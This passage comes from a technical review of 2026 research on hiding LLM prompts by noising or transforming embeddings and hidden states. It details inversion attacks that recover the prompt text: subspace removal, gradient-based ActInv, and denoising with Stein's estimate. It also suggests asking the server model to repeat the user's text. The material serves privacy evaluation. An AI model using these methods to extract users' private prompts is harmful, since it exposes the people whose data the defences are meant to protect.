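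Roopa and Roopa then considered an attacker who can run a transform of this kind repeatedly on chosen texts. The attack has four steps:

1. Run the transform on known texts and subtract the clean vectors, which leaves only the shifts.
2. Find the 64 directions in which those shifts vary most.
3. Remove these 64 directions from the intercepted vectors.
4. Decode what remains by nearest neighbour.

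The attack, which needs no neural network or training, recovered all 2,794 content tokens in 96 new prompts. Plain nearest-neighbour search had failed on 59.7 per cent of the tokens in the same vectors.

It works because the transform's last step can move Qwen3.8-27B's vectors, which have 5,120 numbers, in at most 1,024 directions. The clean vector stays unchanged in the other 4,096 directions, and more training can't alter that. In practice, the shifts were concentrated in so few directions that removing 64 of them was enough.

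Keeping the transform secret doesn't help much, because the attacker can learn the directions from a different transform trained by the same recipe. Roopa and Roopa recovered every content token this way in all 42 pairs they tried. They suspect, but did not test, that an attacker who only watches ordinary traffic could do the same. Many intercepted vectors still decode correctly, and each gives the attacker a matched pair of clean and shifted vectors.

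Random noise in all directions, or a shift that uses the whole space, would make the attack harder. The Stained Glass Transform adds noise, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. But the attack takes so little compute that anyone selling a learned shift should try it on their own method first.

### The objection to these measurements

Jack Fitzsimons rejected the whole approach in *The Emperor's New Embeddings* (2026), a talk in June at PEPR, USENIX's conference on privacy engineering. He argued that tools that promise to hide a model's input while keeping it usable are "too good to be true", that they measure privacy badly, and that there are fundamental limits on how much they can protect. He had worked on the question with Daniel Simmons-Marengo, Tudor Cebere and Damien Desfontaines. The talk's abstract names no product. Fitzsimons is the chief technology officer of Oblivious, which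 sells other privacy technology, so he too has a commercial interest.

The criticism of the measurements is well founded. Roopa and Roopa give the simplest counterexample, a fixed rotation of the whole embedding space. Nearest-neighbour search in the original table then fails completely, but the distances between vectors stay the same, and an attacker who works out the rotation can undo it. A low failure rate for nearest neighbour is therefore enough to reject a defence, but a high failure rate for any single decoder doesn't establish privacy.

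The makers of these tools have published no known reply. Roberts and colleagues could fairly answer that they also estimated mutual information and published the rank attack on their own variant, but neither is a substitute for a trained attack on the full version. Four months after the talk, Roopa and Roopa, who had built such a tool, reached much the same conclusion as Fitzsimons and declined to claim any privacy for their transform.

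The claim about fundamental limits depends on the task. A service that only labels reviews as positive or negative needs about one bit per review, and a transform could in principle remove nearly everything else. A general assistant must be able to quote, summarise and correct the text, so the vectors must let the model recover most of the prompt's content. The server runs that model and has access to its replies. In Cao and colleagues' example, Llama summarised a news story from perturbed vectors and correctly gave the injured dog's name, breed, injuries and home state.

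That example suggests a test that none of the three teams reports. The server could follow the user's vectors with a request, in clean embeddings, that the model repeat the text above. The transforms' training doesn't cover such a request, so the model might not comply. If it did comply, the server could read the prompt without any inversion attack.

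## Noise added after the token embedding

Most of the defences so far change one vector per token, and the server's model runs on the result. Four papers from 2026 instead study noise added to the inputs of single matrix multiplications, to averages of several tokens, to the output of a model's first few layers, and to one vector that represents a whole text. Two report that inversion attacks fail, and the other two report that they succeed. The attacker usually needs something besides the embedding table, but in most cases the provider or every user already has it.

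### Noise that trusted hardware subtracts again

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model never has to tolerate the noise. The user sends ordinary text over a protected connection to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the server whose memory the server's owner cannot read. The TEE tested, Intel's TDX, has no GPU, and running Llama-3.2-3B entirely inside it takes about 14 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. SpliTEE therefore keeps the text inside the TEE and sends only large matrix multiplications to the GPU.

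Before sending an input x, the TEE adds Gaussian noise η. The GPU multiplies the sum by a weight matrix W and returns

W(x + η) = Wx + Wη.

The TEE has computed Wη in advance, so it subtracts that term and continues with Wx. This works only for linear operations, so the TEE handles normalisation, the attention weights and the activation function itself. The GPU does six of the seven multiplications in each layer. The seventh would need so much noise that the subtraction would no longer be accurate. The GPU also does the final multiplication, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The TEE then chooses each output token, so the provider sees neither the prompt nor the reply.

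Since the noise cancels, only rounding error reduces utility. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, and noise 1,000 times larger than the signal uses up three of them. At ε = 1, 84 of 100 replies were identical to the ordinary model's across 200 tokens, and at ε = 10 all of them were.

Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, uses the same subtraction but masks the inputs with random integers, which hide them completely, like a one-time pad. Slalom needs a fresh mask and correction for every multiplication, or about 4 or 5 megabytes per token for Llama-3.2-3B. It also has to round the model's numbers to integers, and none of its 100 replies matched exactly. SpliTEE was up to 43 per cent faster than Slalom but took about eight times as long as the GPU alone.

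### How strong the noise is at ε = 1

SpliTEE takes its ε from Gaussian differential privacy, where ε is the sensitivity divided by σ. This is the ratio written r in the discussion of DP-Forward. With δ at 10⁻⁵, an ε of 1 in SpliTEE corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 in the usual (ε, δ) definition.

For inputs that come straight from a normalisation step, Batan Arachchige and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is at most

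2√d · ‖α‖₄,

where d is 3,072, α is the list of weights that the model learned for that step, and ‖α‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. The bound is loose. The largest single weight could replace ‖α‖₄, and if all the weights were equal, this would reduce the noise by a factor of 7.4. SpliTEE therefore adds more noise than its stated ε requires. At ε = 1, the noise is at least 800 times as long as a typical clean vector.

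The stated ε also covers only one token in one multiplication, while the model sends about 169 multiplications per token to the GPU. By the composition rule for Gaussian noise, the ratio can grow from 1 to 13 for one token and to 130 for a 100-token prompt, which gives no privacy guarantee. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their ε doesn't count all of these multiplications. They argue that a full count would require an overwhelming amount of noise and that their attacks failed anyway, so the case for the system rests largely on the failure of those attacks.

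### A failed attack that should have succeeded

The attacker in these tests is the provider, who has all the model's weights, knows the noise distribution and sees everything the GPU receives. Batan Arachchige and colleagues used 1,800 public texts, with the same noise added, to train a copy of Llama-3.2-3B to write out the prompt from first-layer inputs. They measured token precision, the share of tokens in the attacker's output that also occur somewhere in the prompt. This measure is looser than the token recovery rate because the tokens' positions don't matter.

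At ε = 1, the attacker who combined several inputs from the first layer scored 12.72 per cent, which is lower than the 22.02 per cent of tokens that two unrelated prompts from the test set share on average. When the prompt was a request about the ingredients of bee pollen, a similar attacker produced a rambling passage about romantic relationships.

The attack also failed at ε = 1000, where semantic similarity between the reconstructions and the prompts was only 6.55 per cent. At ε = 2500 the similarity rose to 78.41 per cent, close to the result without noise. Batan Arachchige and colleagues take this as a sign that ε = 1 is safe by a wide margin.

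The geometry suggests that the attack was weak. In the first layer, the query, key and value matrices multiply the token's normalised row of the embedding table. An attacker who has the table and the weights α can normalise every row the same way and look for the nearest one. Without noise, this lookup would recover practically every token, yet the trained attacker's precision was 71.77 per cent.

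If the coordinates of the normalised rows are roughly independent, two typical tokens would lie between 13σ and 95σ apart at ε = 1000, depending on how evenly the weights α are spread. Nearest neighbour recovers 42 per cent of tokens in the simplified table when tokens are about 6σ apart, so it should recover nearly all of them at 13σ. By this estimate, the text becomes readable between ε = 60 and ε = 470, not between 1000 and 2500.

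That is still well above ε = 1, where the noise seems to hide the token for a single multiplication. The tests combined inputs from only one layer, so it is less clear what an attacker could learn by combining inputs from all 28.

### Repairing the text afterwards

Batan Arachchige and colleagues also gave the reconstructions to GPT-5.4, which they asked to correct broken wording and merge repeated fragments without adding anything new. Without noise, this raised token precision from 71.77 to 89.20 per cent. At ε = 1, precision barely changed, rising from 13.14 to 14.93 per cent for the attacker who used only the query, key and value inputs.

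GPT-5.4 mostly removed wrong words and restored few missing ones. The F1 score, which also reflects how much of the prompt the attacker recovered, rose only from 70.30 to 79.03 per cent. Together with the new precision, this implies that the attacker recovered somewhat over 70 per cent of the original tokens, about as many as before.

The failure at ε = 1 reveals little about the noised vectors because GPT-5.4, unlike BeamClean, had only the tokens that the first attacker had already chosen. A repair test can therefore show that a bad reconstruction can't be repaired, but not that the vectors are safe.

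### Averaging four tokens into one vector

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a second defence, which removes detail before adding noise. The user's machine runs ModernBERT-large, a text encoder small enough for an ordinary processor. The encoder produces one vector per token, and each vector depends on the surrounding text. The user's machine then averages every block of four vectors into one, adds the same spherical Laplace noise as Split-and-Denoise, and rescales the result to length 1. On the server, a Llama model fine-tuned on such vectors writes the answer.

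A nearest-neighbour search of an embedding table can't recover text from an average of four context-dependent vectors, because no row of the table matches that average. The attacker needs the encoder, which every user has, and some shadow data to run through it.

The table gives accuracy for the scheme with Llama-3.1-8B at ε = 75, the setting that Yoon and colleagues use in their main tests.

| Task | Without noise | With noise |
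|---|---|---|
| Choosing a diagnosis (Pri-DDX) | 92.8% | 59.2% |
| Legal questions (Pri-SLJA) | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 89.3% | 70.9% |

Yoon and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They report that Laplace noise protected better than Gaussian noise at every ε. With Gaussian noise, the attacker scored above 0.2 even at low ε.

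This probably reflects the amount of noise more than its shape. In d = 1,024 dimensions, spherical Laplace noise is nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation per coordinate of about √d/ε, or 32/ε. For vectors of length 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of 9.7/ε. If Yoon and colleagues used that formula, their Laplace noise was more than three times as strong as their Gaussian noise at the same ε. A fair comparison would use Laplace and Gaussian noise of matching length.

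### How far the attacks were adapted

The basic attacker was GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, which Yoon and colleagues trained to write out the prompt from the averaged vectors. On the synthetic patient descriptions of Pri-DDX, it stayed below 0.25 at ε = 75. They then tried three other attacks:

- Training GPT-2 on vectors with the same noise raised the score to 0.44. With blocks of eight tokens it was 0.34, and with blocks of sixteen 0.18.
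- Replacing GPT-2 with a Llama model that had already learned to read the encoder's vectors gave 0.39.
- A search that needs no training, in which a language model proposes texts and keeps those whose vectors best match the target, recovered almost nothing.

The attacks were adapted to the defence, though perhaps not fully. The paper's descriptions conflict on whether the basic attack was trained on noised vectors, so it is unclear whether any test combined such training with the better language model.

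The ROUGE-L scores are also hard to interpret, because every patient description follows the same template and an attacker gets credit for reproducing it. In a separate test at the same ε, the attacker almost never recovered the patient's age or medical history. It recovered 10 per cent of the symptoms and did little better than chance at identifying the patient's sex. Yoon and colleagues give no such breakdown for the stronger attackers.

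The scheme's own accuracy is better evidence of how much of the text survives the noise. In SQuAD, the answer to each question is a phrase from a passage. The server received both passage and question only as noised vectors, and its model produced the right phrase 71 per cent of the time. When it received text garbled by word-by-word noise instead, it was right less than 2 per cent of the time. Background knowledge therefore explains little of the 71 per cent, and the vectors must carry exact names and dates.

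The noised embeddings may not carry the whole prompt. The encoder reads the question together with the passage and is trained to make the answer easy to find, so the rest of the passage could be better hidden. An attacker could check this by fine-tuning the server's noise-trained Llama to write out whole prompts. None of the three attacks started from that model.

### Solving for the whole input at once

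The ActInv attack in *What Does the Server See?* needs no training examples and no language model. The user's machine runs the first five layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states. The attacker is again the provider, who has the weights of those five layers. ActInv starts with random token vectors at every position and runs them through the five layers. It then adjusts the vectors by gradient descent, for 2,000 steps, until the output points in nearly the same direction as the intercepted hidden states. It replaces each vector with the nearest row of the embedding table only at the end.

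Without a defence, this recovered more than 99 per cent of the tokens from most of the Qwen3 models tested, including one with 30 billion parameters. The next table shows how Gaussian noise affected the results on general questions from the AlpacaEval collection. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and the answer score is GPT-4o's average rating of the replies, from 0 to 4.

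| Model | Noise variance | Precision | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.01 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.1 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| Falcon3-1B | 1 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

On Falcon3-1B, the noise ruined the answers at much lower levels than were needed to hide the text. On Qwen3-0.6B, answer quality and text recovery both collapsed somewhere between a variance of 0.1 and 1. No variances in between were tested, so one of them might hide the text and keep the answers usable, but the answers had already lost some quality at 0.1.

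ActInv tolerates this much noise even though its search doesn't filter it. The search can adjust as many numbers as the hidden states contain, so it can fit the noise along with the text. The noise causes errors in the recovered token vectors, but the final step removes them by rounding each vector to the nearest token. This works because the tokens are far enough apart, as they are in the embedding table itself.

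An earlier attack, PIA, uses a language model when it turns vectors back into tokens. On Qwen3-8B without noise, PIA scored 98.5 per cent and ActInv 99.5. When the defender set half of each hidden state to zero, PIA still scored 95.6 and ActInv 96.6. The hidden states alone were enough to identify nearly every token, so context could add little.

The same paper proposes a defence, PriPert, which also zeroes part of each hidden state but chooses the entries to mislead an inversion. When it zeroed half the entries in Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states, ActInv's precision fell to 37 per cent while the answer score stayed at 2.92, a much better trade-off between privacy and answer quality than Gaussian noise gives.

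The paper argues that ActInv is already an adapted attack because cosine distance ignores entries that are zero. This is only partly true, because zeros in the intercepted vector drop out of the inner product, but the candidate vector's full length still counts in the denominator. The search therefore favours inputs whose hidden states are also near zero in those positions, although the real prompt's were not. An attacker could avoid this error by comparing only the nonzero entries of the intercepted vector, and PriPert's results may be worse against such an attack.

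### One noised vector for a whole text

Search engines and document databases often store a single vector for each text. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) attack such vectors after the service has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. Earlier work had found that this much noise defeats standard inversion attacks but barely affects searches.

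The attacker only needs to be able to submit text and receive noised vectors, and doesn't need the embedding table or any model weights. The attacker first submits one text of their own several times. Only the noise changes between replies, so the attacker can estimate the noise variance from the spread of the replies. With 768 coordinates per vector, ten replies are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1 per cent.

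The attacker then trains a network h to remove noise without having seen a clean vector. A result in statistics known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes this possible. For a noised vector y with d coordinates, the quantity

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

equals, on average, the squared distance between h(y) and the clean vector. The divergence, div h, adds up how strongly each output coordinate reacts to its own input coordinate. A network that merely copied its input would have a first term of zero and a divergence of d, for a total of dσ², which is exactly the energy of the noise it failed to remove. To do better, the network has to learn what clean vectors tend to look like.

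A second network, based on the language model T5, turns the denoised vector into a draft text. A third network improves the draft by embedding it through the same service and comparing the result with the target vector. The service adds fresh noise to the draft's vector, so the difference between the two vectors contains twice the noise variance. Wang and colleagues therefore denoise both vectors before comparing them.

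They tested texts of up to 32 tokens on two embedding models. BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences, from 0 to 1.

| Attack | BLEU, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, vectors without noise | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Standard attack, trained on noised vectors | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Denoising first | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Denoising and text generation trained together | 0.49 | 0.32 |

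The attack also worked on kinds of text absent from its training data, including medical exam questions, where it scored 0.49. It scored only 0.08 on news articles, but even the attack on clean vectors scored only 0.10 on those.

On GTR-base, denoising removed only 29 per cent of the squared error before the joint training, yet the BLEU score nearly doubled. Like DeepInvert's renormalisation, denoising adds no information but makes the input easier to decode. The earlier finding that this noise stops inversion applied to only one attack.

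An attacker could probably do better still by sending each of their own texts repeatedly and averaging the replies. This would give nearly clean vectors for training and for checking drafts, leaving noise only on the target. Wang and colleagues mention that this is possible but don't do it. A service could prevent it by storing one noised vector per text, which would also block the variance estimate. That might not help much, because an attack trained at a standard deviation of 0.01 still scored 0.40 when the noise was twice as strong.

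### Why the outcomes differ

The amount of noise explains most of the contrast. The Gaussian-channel result used for DP-Forward also implies that one noised first-layer input in SpliTEE at ε = 1 gives the GPU at most about 0.003 bits of information about a typical token. In the pooled scheme at ε = 75, each vector can carry about 4 bits for its four tokens, if the averages have length 1 before the noise is added, as the privacy analysis assumes. A noised GTR-base vector could carry about 1,000 bits, more than the 480 that are enough to write out any 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

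SpliTEE can use such heavy noise because the TEE subtracts it before the model continues its computation. In the other three systems, the noise the user adds stays in the data the server processes. SpliTEE's protection is therefore not evidence that a user without trusted hardware could have both privacy and good answers. SpliTEE's users also have to trust the hardware, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE itself out of scope.

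Compression alone gives limited protection. The sentence vectors compress up to 32 tokens into 768 numbers, yet the attacker still recovered much of the wording. In the pooled scheme, larger blocks help because the user sends fewer vectors, each with as much noise as before. Increasing the block size from four tokens to sixteen cuts the total information to a quarter, but it also lowered accuracy on the legal questions from 90 to 76 per cent.

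Limiting what the attacker knew made less difference than adding noise. The attacker with the least knowledge succeeded with only query access to the embedding service. The attacker on SpliTEE failed despite having all the model's weights. At ε = 1 the failure was due to the noise, and at ε = 1000 it was most likely due to a weakness in the attack itself.

An attack that decodes with a language model also needs something to check the model's guesses against. The training-free search that failed on the pooled vectors is a version of ZSInvert, an attack by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. Wang and colleagues ran ZSInvert on the noised sentence vectors. On GTR-base, it found texts with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the target but a BLEU score of only 0.01, which means they matched the topic but not the wording. BeamClean can check each token against its own vector, but a single vector for a whole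 text gives only one similarity score, and many different wordings can score well. The attacks that did recover wording from such vectors had learned from millions of examples how particular words affect them.
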